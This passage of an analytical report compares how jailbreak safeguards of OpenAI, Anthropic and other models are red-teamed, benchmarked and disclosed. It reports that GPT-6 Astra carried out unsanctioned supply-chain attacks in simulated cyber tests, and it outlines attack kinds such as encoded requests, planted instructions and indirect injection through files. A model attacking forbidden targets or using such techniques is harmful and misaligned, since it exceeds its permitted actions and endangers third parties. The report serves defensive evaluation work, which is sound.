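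OpenAI's own red-teamers had more success. Known jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no qualifying exploits, but a search for new techniques found more jailbreaks that obtained help with exploit development. The outside firms' failure to find a serious jailbreak therefore did not mean that none existed. OpenAI added mitigations and was still testing them when it published the card. Its staff and automated attackers could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The outside firms received feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the stack, while their counterparts in the GPT-5.6 tests could also read the safety reasoner's written reasoning.

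OpenAI's account of Astra's jailbreak testing includes no round by UK AISI. The institute did test Astra before release, but the results it published concern the model's own behaviour, and by mid-November its list of red-team publications had no entry on Astra's misuse safeguards. The public record therefore does not show whether the team that jailbroke GPT-5.6 in every round could also have jailbroken Astra.

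The results also apply only to certain accounts. Vetted security professionals can use a looser configuration called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI found that Astra completed 92% of requests to build a proof-of-concept exploit in this configuration, compared with 2.4% in the default one. An impostor who gained access to Daybreak Blue would not need a jailbreak for this kind of work. The main barrier to such an impostor is identity checks, which jailbreak tests don't measure.

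### A stricter system or a better one?

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's biological safeguards with its own set of requests, called BioTIER. SecureBio thinks a model should refuse some of these requests, and the rest are benign. An answer counts as a refusal if the system blocks it or a panel of AI models judges that it avoids the substance of the question.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
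|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Benign requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra let through about half as many harmful requests as Sol, but it turned away almost five times as many benign ones. A system that had simply become stricter, with no improvement in judgement, could show the same change. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure called *d′*, the distance between two groups as a system perceives them:

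d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) + z(share of benign requests allowed)

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sol's result is about 2.7 (0.418 + 2.326) and Astra's is about 2.6 (0.950 + 1.675). By this calculation, which is not SecureBio's, Astra was more cautious than Sol but no better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

The calculation assumes that both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, and Sol's 99% may be based on only a few refusals, so the two values are too close to rank. The results also differ on OpenAI's own biology prompts, where the model without its monitors responded safely to 99.8% of severe prompts, up from 94.3% for Sol, while its rate of answering benign prompts fell only from 98.9% to 97.8%. The same formula gives a rise from about 3.9 to 4.9. The results probably differ because OpenAI trains its models to follow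 its own policy, and SecureBio draws the boundary elsewhere. SecureBio also noted that the answers Sol did give varied considerably in risk, which a refusal rate does not measure.

### GPT-6.2 Astra: a weak layer behind a working stack

SecureBio also tested the next flagship. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes several variants of the same underlying model. One had the full production safeguards, one had its biological classifiers switched off, and one had no biological safeguards.

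With the classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests in the same condition. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request in the test. Every variant with production safeguards had refused throughout.

An ordinary user would have noticed nothing wrong, because the classifiers compensated for the model's weakness. The defence as a whole still passed the test, but anyone who got around the classifiers would have met almost no resistance from the model itself. This is the clearest published example of a fault that outsiders found because a developer let them switch off a layer of the defence.

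SecureBio had only three working weeks to test OpenAI's model, including one for the updated launch candidates. It got access on October 26, sent preliminary findings on October 30, received the updated candidates on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17. One week was enough to rerun a set of requests and confirm a repair, but it would have left little time for an adaptive attack on the repaired version.

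The fault was part of a wider decline. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of the launch. In a commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that it had observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting this plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

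### Tests with the safeguards off

Several of the best-known government tests of these models measured their capabilities rather than their jailbreak defences. UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's hacking ability as well as attacking its safeguards, using both the launch version and one with reduced refusals for the hacking tests. OpenAI reports that the model solved 90.5% of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks within five attempts. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten tries, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

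CAISI's cyber test of GPT-5.5 also measured capability rather than safeguards. Its experts worked partly with the launch version and switched to the version with reduced refusals when the launch version declined to help. Those refusals would have counted as successes in a safeguard test, but here they obstructed the measurement.

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI tested whether the model would attack forbidden targets on its own initiative during a simulated cyber evaluation. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The testers had switched off the cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them, so the result does not show how often the classifiers would have stopped these attacks.

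*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (UK AISI, December 2026) reports that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network, which has no deliberately planted way in. UK AISI states that it had disabled the cyber safeguards and that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

Such tests are relevant to safeguards in one way, because they show what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. In April, GPT-5.5 without its safeguards could occasionally take over a small, poorly defended network. By December, Astra without its safeguards could break into a carefully designed one. An attacker who spends six hours finding a jailbreak would gain much more from the later model, so safeguards have to keep getting stronger just to hold the risk steady.

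### Are safeguards getting stronger?

The outside tests of OpenAI's four flagships differ in almost every respect that affects the result.

| Model (2026) | Testers | Harm area | Reported access to the safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Cyber | Not reported | Universal jailbreak in six hours, repairs unconfirmed |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | Cyber | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording, live labels | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
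| GPT-5.6 | Four private firms | Cyber and biology | Monitor's reasoning, live labels | All findings mitigated |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private firms | Cyber, others not specified | Blocking decisions at different stages | No jailbreak that met the criteria |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Biology | A safeguarded configuration | 82.9% of harmful requests refused |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Biology | Safeguards on, partly off and fully off | Weak refusals found and repaired |

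The published results don't show whether the cyber safeguards improved between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. UK AISI needed only hours to break them in both cases, although OpenAI says the newer safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as earlier ones. The institute could see the GPT-5.6 classifiers' decisions as they happened, and it had attacked the previous model only months before. These advantages could have sped up its testers enough to offset even a much stronger defence.

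Between GPT-5.6 and Astra, by contrast, UK AISI dropped out of the reported tests, the private firms saw less of the safeguards, and OpenAI described its criteria for a serious jailbreak differently. Each of these changes could make a defence look better even if it stayed the same. Some of the improvement is probably real, though. Old jailbreaks and their variants no longer produced exploits, and on OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks the model alone refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for Sol. Nobody has published how long a skilled outsider would need to jailbreak Astra, so it is unknown how much longer this takes than before.

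The evidence of progress is stronger for biology, at least up to 2025. The system that took UK AISI seven hours to break required a new kind of attack, whereas the one that took ten minutes was broken with a public attack. A change in the kind of attack needed is harder to explain by luck than a change in the time taken. Later published results from outside testers on biology are mostly refusal rates on set requests and reports of repaired jailbreaks, which don't extend this comparison.

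Strong defences in one model also don't always carry over to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals worsened before they improved. In late September, OpenAI launched the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna with the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts rather than Astra's. Because all four flagships come from one company, their results can't show whether the tenfold gap that UK AISI measured between two developers has narrowed.

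In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Shared ratings would make it easier to compare the severity of what different teams find, but they would not correct for differences in the testers' time, skill or access. To correct for those, a developer could have the same team attack the previous model again, using the team's current access and experience. If GPT-5.6 took six hours to jailbreak and GPT-5.5 took twenty minutes under the same conditions, the defences would have improved a great deal, even though the record would show six hours for both models. No company has published a comparison of this kind.

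## What can red-teamers measure without the developer's help?

Anyone who can pay for access to several companies' models can run the same attacks on all of them and name the models when publishing the results. UK AISI also works with several developers, but it left out the names when it reported how much their defences differed. For comparisons between named products, the public relies mainly on testers with ordinary access, who build shared benchmarks, retest defences that other researchers have published, and enter open prize competitions.

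### Shared benchmarks

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark designed to make jailbreak studies comparable. Earlier studies calculated costs and success rates in incompatible ways, and many withheld their prompts. The benchmark contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request for a business plan for a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that have misused donations. A defence that blocks both is reacting to the topic rather than the danger. The benchmark also archives successful attack prompts so that other researchers can rerun them.

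Chao and colleagues also compared six automated judges with human experts on 300 examples. A simple rule that searched for certain phrases matched the experts' verdicts only 56% of the time and counted 64.2% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks. The best judge, a language model with a custom prompt, matched the experts 90.7% of the time and counted 11.6% of the harmless answers as jailbreaks.

Even the best judge's errors can distort a measured failure rate. If a defence fails on 5% of prompts, then at the error rates Chao and colleagues measured, the phrase-matching rule would give a failure rate of about 66%, and the best judge would give about 16%. The 300 examples included harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the errors may be smaller in ordinary use. But an attack success rate from an early study that relied on phrase matching may reflect the judge's errors more than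 the defence's weaknesses.

The MLCommons consortium built a larger benchmark, described in *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025). Its draft version 0.5 tested 39 text models on 1,200 prompts covering 12 kinds of harm, then applied publicly known jailbreak techniques to every prompt. The share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. Every model did worse under attack, and 35 of the 39 dropped at least one grade on a five-grade scale.

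That average gives every technique the same weight, although a few accounted for most of the effect and one had almost none. An attacker who knows which techniques work would drop the rest, so the average understates the danger from such an attacker.

The automated evaluator may have exaggerated the drop, however. When Goel and colleagues checked it on attack prompts, it marked 29.7% of the safe answers as unsafe. At that rate, it would have marked at least 29.7% of all answers to the plain prompts as unsafe, but it marked only 20.1%. Its false-alarm rate must therefore be lower on plain prompts, so some of the 19.8-point drop may come from the evaluator rather than the attacks. Goel and colleagues say this accuracy would be unacceptable in a finished benchmark but consider the evaluator consistent enough to grade models in a draft benchmark.

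The MLCommons draft reported its results anonymously. It covered only models with downloadable weights, so it shows how well the models' trained refusals resist jailbreaks, but not how well the monitors and account bans that protect commercial products work. MLCommons keeps the exact attack prompts secret, whereas Chao and colleagues published theirs. Secrecy keeps the prompts from attackers but also prevents other researchers from checking the result.

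MLCommons released version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October, having planned it for early 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* points out that FAR.AI's leaderboard covers only weapons and cyberattacks, leaving out harms such as hate and self-harm that general-purpose products also face. This limits the leaderboard as a measure of overall safety. But developers have put most of their safeguard effort into weapons and cyberattacks, so FAR.AI's results are more useful for judging a full safeguard stack.

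FAR.AI's leaderboard is the independent benchmark closest to a joint test. In the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues attacked AI companies' flagship models through the same programming interfaces that paying customers use. They combined simple, mostly public techniques into attacks, assembling 1,000 attacks at random and 500 under the guidance of one experienced red-teamer.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
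|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For the weaker models, the expert raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. Every model faced the same attacks, so differences in the testers' skill or access can't explain the gap between companies, although they could in the joint tests.

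The benchmark is much less informative about the best-defended models. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 or its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although UK AISI had jailbroken both. A test that both models pass can't show whether the newer one is better defended. Adaptive attacks are the most likely to distinguish between two strong defences, but they cost too much to run on this scale.

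For weaker systems, the method can track changes between versions. Grok 4.5 had none of the universal biology jailbreaks that expert-guided attacks had produced for Grok 4.3. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that developers usually describe their safeguards by comparing a model with its predecessor, which doesn't show how the model compares with competitors.

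### Retests of published defences

Academics who invent a defence often publish enough detail for others to rebuild it. An independent tester can then study it as closely as its inventors did, which is rarely possible with a commercial product.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had human red-teamers attack several jailbreak defences through multi-turn conversations. The testers succeeded on more than 70% of the harmful requests. The reported success rates for automated single-message attacks on the same defences were in the single digits. The original tests did not include extended conversations, which is how most people use a chatbot.

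Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past most of 12 published defences. Two of those defences are meant to stop prompt injection. One marks the untrusted text, and the other repeats the user's instructions after it. Against a benchmark's fixed attacks, success rates were as low as 1%, but an automated adaptive search raised them above 95% for both defences. In a competition with more than 500 participants, people found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

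A third defence adds an optimised instruction to the model's prompt to make it resist jailbreaks. Two automated methods beat it 96% and 98% of the time. The same kinds of attack worked against all three defences as against an undefended model. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had beaten the defence rather than fooled the grader.

A near-zero attack success rate in the paper that introduces a defence is weak evidence that the defence works, especially because its inventors have little reason to spend months trying to break it.

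The retests are weaker evidence about commercial products, because Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own rather than combined with others. The results also can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because the team tested each one on the benchmark from its original paper. The testers were independent of the defences' inventors, but several worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

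### The Gray Swan competition

A competition brings in far more attackers than a research team can employ. Developers sometimes run competitions themselves, as Anthropic did for its classifiers in 2025. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, the security company Gray Swan worked with UK AISI to run the largest public competition at the time, which covered many companies' models at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results.

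Almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents built on 22 models from eight companies, without knowing which model they were attacking. Each of the 44 scenarios gave an agent simulated tools and rules to follow. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to obtain another person's records. Every model failed repeatedly in every scenario, and more than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%.

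Gray Swan (2025) published the percentage of conversations in which participants succeeded against each model. The lowest was 1.47%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on, and the highest was 6.49%, for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

This difference nearly disappeared against the best attackers. The top five participants each had exactly 924 distinct successes, so they had apparently beaten all 44 scenarios on 21 of the 22 models. The success rates therefore indicate how much work a model's defences made for the average participant, but they don't identify a model that could keep out a skilled attacker.

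The prizes rewarded distinct successes, so participants had little reason to reuse an attack on a model they had already beaten. To measure how often known attacks succeed, the competition's organisers ran 4,700 of the successful ones on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the agents broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. Within ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models, including two that had not been in the competition. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones, and models from the same developer often had the same weaknesses.

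Indirect attacks, which hide instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a log file, succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed straight into the conversation. Both averages are higher than the 3.4% success rate across all attempts, evidently because the paper counts attempts differently from the competition's headline totals. Success rates from different competitions can't be compared unless the competitions define an attempt in the same way.

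The grading probably favoured the attackers slightly. Either a program or a panel of three language models judged each attempt, and a participant whose attempt was judged a failure could appeal to a stronger model and then to people at UK AISI. But nobody had a reason to appeal against a mistaken success. In one scenario the agent was forbidden to write French, and a participant passed the automatic check by getting the agent to repeat "week-end" 100 times.

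UK AISI later used the competition's attacks to compare capability with robustness and found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.097). For example, GPT-4.5 was about ten times larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but attackers succeeded slightly more often against it (2.58% versus 2.41%).

The correlation of about 0.31 between capability and robustness comes from so few models that the true relationship could be considerably stronger. If the calculation used the 19 models from the replay test, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.17 to 0.67. At the upper end, capability would account for about 45% of the variation in robustness. The data are enough to show that capability doesn't guarantee robustness, but not that it makes no difference.

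UK AISI was the competition's main sponsor and a judge, and its American counterpart helped with the judging. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies also contributed to the $171,800 in prizes, and the sponsoring companies received the full set of attacks. Developers supplied some of the models, and some were unreleased at the time. Seven remained anonymous after the competition at the companies' request, and none of these was among the eight most robust. The participants were independent and had no inside information.

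The scenarios mostly tested whether agents followed everyday business rules, such as not selling a drug above its legal price. They did not measure the main subject of the joint tests, the monitors that developers have built against biological weapons.

### What ordinary access hides

A company can change a model, its hidden instructions or its monitors without changing the product's name. Chao and colleagues list changes to commercial interfaces among the reasons jailbreak studies are hard to reproduce. If an attack works on Monday and fails on Friday, the company may have blocked it deliberately or changed something unrelated. It may have changed nothing, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

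Outsiders can reduce this problem by testing quickly and publishing the dates, as FAR.AI did with two one-week rounds. They can also run the same small set of prompts at the start and end of a study to see whether the results change. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as the researcher keeps it.

Outsiders also can't see which layer stopped an attack or failed to. FAR.AI scored the text each product returned, which is the combined result of all its layers. These scores are enough to rank products, and they reflect what a real attacker would experience, but they are much less useful for repairing the defences. FAR.AI could recommend monitors and independent filters in general, but it could not tell Google or xAI which part of their existing defences had let an attack through.

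Red-teamers can make some indirect checks. Timm and colleagues sent their harmful requests without a jailbreak and also asked each model whether the requests were harmful. In chemistry and explosives, where their experts had sometimes disagreed about how dangerous a request was, every model classified almost all of the requests as harmful and refused them. Successful attacks in those areas had therefore usually overcome a refusal, rather than used a request the model would have answered anyway.

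The most basic obstacle is that companies forbid this kind of testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that trying to obtain harmful answers violates companies' usage policies. Promises to protect security researchers may not apply, because many companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that contain those promises.

A company that detects jailbreak attempts can close the researcher's account. The ban is evidence that the account-level safeguard works, but it also ends the testing, so nobody learns whether the other safeguards would have withstood further attempts. Independent researchers who need their accounts for other work may avoid the most dangerous subjects, where the public most needs evidence.

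### Legal protection for researchers

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. Researchers need both promises, because legal protection is of little use to someone who has lost access to the model.

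The second commitment is harder for a company to keep, because a researcher and a criminal can send identical prompts and the criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted institutions, such as universities, decide who qualifies. That would protect researchers an institution can vouch for, but it would do less for the hobbyists who find many of the jailbreaks that circulate online.

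In 2025 Longpre and other researchers added a proposal for reporting flaws, under which researchers would agree not to harm real users or systems, to protect people's privacy, and to give the company time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that a report include the system, the time of the test, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For harmful answers, it should also include statistics on how often they appear.

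These details would help with two of the measurement problems. The company can use the time of the test to work out which version the researcher attacked, even if the system has changed since. It can use the statistics to tell an attack that works nine times in ten from one that worked once by luck.

### Disclosure programmes

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 companies selling AI products offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI in their policies. Most of these companies don't build leading models, but building a product on someone else's model can still add weaknesses.

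In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *From bugs to bypasses*, which gives advice on programmes for reporting ways around AI safeguards. Only some of these programmes pay for reports. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the advice drew partly on UK AISI's experience of judging the Gray Swan competition.

The two bodies advise companies to get their ordinary security management in order first, since a company that can't handle reports properly will gain little from more of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the other main points. A programme should define its scope clearly so participants know what counts as a success. The company should review its own system and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting the public to look for more.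 Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique identifier.

They also warn that sorting and managing the reports can be expensive, and that having a programme does not by itself make a model safer. They leave several questions open, including how to judge how severe a bypass is without knowing where the model will be used, and how companies should cooperate when one attack works on several models.

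By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both ran paid programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Researchers had to be accepted into a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement, and they needed the company's consent to publish their findings. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed.

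Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 was more open. Anyone could submit a report without signing an agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and send it to other affected companies. Anthropic did not pay for reports. The company set up the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over an alleged cyber jailbreak, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness to that pressure.

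Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google says that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also found that Google's reporting tools had no place to describe a method of attack. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

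Both writers have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which also tests unreleased models for many developers. Gleave's experience suggests that even well-connected testers have limited influence. Developers listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how serious its findings are and decide for themselves when to act on them.

Secrecy is reasonable until a jailbreak is fixed, but a permanent confidentiality agreement also keeps the result out of the public record. If a paid programme finds 20 universal jailbreaks and the company fixes them all, outsiders may never learn how many were found or how long the repairs took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the prompts and harmful answers secret while letting researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also inform governments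 and any other company whose models have the same weakness.

That last provision matters because, as the Gray Swan competition showed, an attack on one company's model often works on another's. *FLARE-AI* (2026) audited 12 reporting systems and found that people who discover flaws often don't know where to report them, and that the organisations receiving reports rarely share them. The resulting tool aims to reach everyone affected by sending one report to several recipients, including the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the center's experts will review the reports and arrange disclosure with the affected companies where they think it is warranted.

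Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive the tool's reports when it launched in July 2026. Developers don't have to join, and a company that receives a report still decides how serious the jailbreak is and when to fix it.

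## Which approach better measures a defence that is not yet released?

Only people with access from the developer can test an unreleased defence, whether they are a few experts with inside information, an invited crowd or the general public. Anthropic has tried all three with its Constitutional Classifiers. It trains these monitors on examples that a language model writes to fit a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.

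### The invited bounty

Anthropic ran its first bounty on the classifiers for two months before it published the method in early 2025. It chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. Participants received a description of the system and ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it drew answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. None of the 113 reports that participants submitted met this standard.

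Anthropic says the red-teaming took more than 3,000 hours. It estimated the time from usage logs and calibrated the estimate with participants' accounts, which gave a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The published figure is therefore near the low end, but if participants overstated their hours, the whole range is too high.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have sold it. The result also depends on the rule that an attack must answer all ten questions. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected at the time that an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap (Willison, 2025). Nine reports answered more than six questions at the half-detail standard, but none answered more than five when the answers had to be as detailed as an unprotected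 model's.

Sharma and colleagues found that the best-scoring reports had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it looked innocent, and others obtained very long answers that happened to mention many items on the grader's list. Because even these doubtful successes counted towards a universal jailbreak, the absence of one is more impressive. But the lenient grading also means that participants spent some of the 3,000 hours attacking the grader.

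The choice of questions mattered too. Only four reports contained an adequate answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest. When an attack must produce answers to every question, one unusually hard question can decide the result.

### The public challenge

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count apparently leaves out anyone who tried that level and failed.

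Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did so in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak. Another used a borderline universal jailbreak, which needed substantial changes for some questions and had to include parts of the answer to the last question. The other two passed with several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

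Before the challenge, Sharma and colleagues tested a more practical set of chemical-weapons classifiers using only automated attacks. The classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, and no single way of altering the prompts produced answers to all ten test questions. Yet people found a universal jailbreak for a system covering the same subject in less than a week.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. With a live product, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

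### What a null result rules out

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, as in the earlier calculations, the chance that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3/*T*. Testers found none in the 3,000 hours of Anthropic's first bounty, so we can be 95% confident that similarly skilled testers would find fewer than one per 1,000 hours on average. This result can't distinguish a defence that would fail after 2,000 hours from one that would last a million.

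The public challenge produced one clear universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, and the bounty produced none. The 95% interval for the challenge's rate runs from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000, which overlaps almost entirely with the rates consistent with the bounty's result. If the two systems were equally hard to break and testers found one universal jailbreak in the combined 6,700 hours, there would be a 55% chance that they found it in the challenge. These results therefore give no reason to think that one system was stronger.

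However, the rate was probably not constant. If the four winners had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing in the last two would have been about 0.7% ((2/7)⁴). Working through the levels took time, and the prizes, announced on the third day, may have attracted more effort. But the late finishes also suggest that people had to learn how the system behaved before they could beat it.

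The total hours spent on a test can be misleading if a jailbreak takes one person a long time to find. In Anthropic's first bounty, 3,000 hours spread evenly over 183 active participants is only about 16 hours each, or 26 using the mean estimate of total hours. In its later bounties, universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find for one version of the defence, and the only one found for another version took 100. Many participants in the first bounty may therefore have stopped too soon, and the same 3,000 hours split among 30 people working 100 hours each could have produced a different result.

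A null result also applies only to testers like those who took part. Anthropic's two-stage system withstood the company's bounty, but outside experts later broke it.

### What government testers added

With their inside access, CAISI and UK AISI found several kinds of weakness in the classifiers, according to Anthropic:

- planted text that misled the classifiers
- encoded requests
- harmful material disguised in ways that exploited the design of the particular defence

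They also built an automated system that turned a weaker attack into an effective universal jailbreak.

Many of these attacks resemble those from the public challenge, where successful participants also used encodings, planted instructions and disguised wording. The government teams differed in using attacks fitted to the design and the automated search. Anthropic says that bounties produce many varied reports, while specialist teams find subtler problems. The overlap suggests that the two approaches differ in degree, although the published descriptions are too general to show how similar the attacks were.

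Anthropic hasn't published how many universal jailbreaks the government teams found or how long the teams took to find them. Their results show which weaknesses existed, but their rate of discovery can't be compared with the public challenge's rate of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours.

### Later bounties and the successor

In May 2025, Anthropic invited participants to attack an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The programme ended on May 18, and on May 22 its participants moved to a new one for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with that model, reports that the bounty and other red-teaming had found "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that the company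 had identified fixes.

The tests had missed at least one universal jailbreak. *Claude 4 You*, a commentary on the release of Opus 4, reports that FAR.AI found a simple one for the model's new safeguards in a six-hour test.

Cunningham and colleagues later published results for four versions of the system. The last-generation version checked questions and answers separately. The exchange classifier read each answer together with the question that produced it, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. The two-stage version put a classifier that needs less compute in front of the exchange classifier, and the production version replaced that first classifier with a monitor of the model's internal activity. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got adequate answers to at least six of the eight target questions.

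| Version | Model guarded | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

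Counting high-risk vulnerabilities partly addresses Willison's objection, since an attack no longer has to work on every question to appear in the results. Dividing the count by the number of queries adjusts for campaigns of different sizes. The rate fell from 1.9 vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries in the last-generation system to 0.5 in the production system.

That improvement may be due to chance. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a gap at least this favourable to the newer one would still occur about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger when the three newer versions are combined, with eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries compared with 13 in 695,000. A gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. These calculations are not in the paper, and they assume that each vulnerability was found independently.

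The campaigns also differed in ways that could have changed the rate. For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions. It also gave participants practice questions with their scoring rubrics, which it says improved the submissions. Better-prepared participants should find more attacks, so the lower rates are somewhat stronger evidence that the defence improved. But if the lower pay discouraged people from submitting narrower attacks, the rates could have fallen without any improvement in the defence.

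Anthropic had to use judgement even in counting the queries. It included only those from users whose queries the classifiers blocked more than 5% of the time, because some people might have been using the free access for other purposes. This rule would also exclude a careful attacker who rarely triggered a block.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* emphasises that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the production system. Participants had spent about 1,736 hours on it. By the earlier calculation, that rules out only rates above one discovery per 580 hours. This limit is weaker than the one from the first prototype bounty only because the test was shorter. A bounty with human participants was also unlikely to show how well the system would withstand an automated attack like the one Zhu and colleagues reported four months later.

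### Opposite biases

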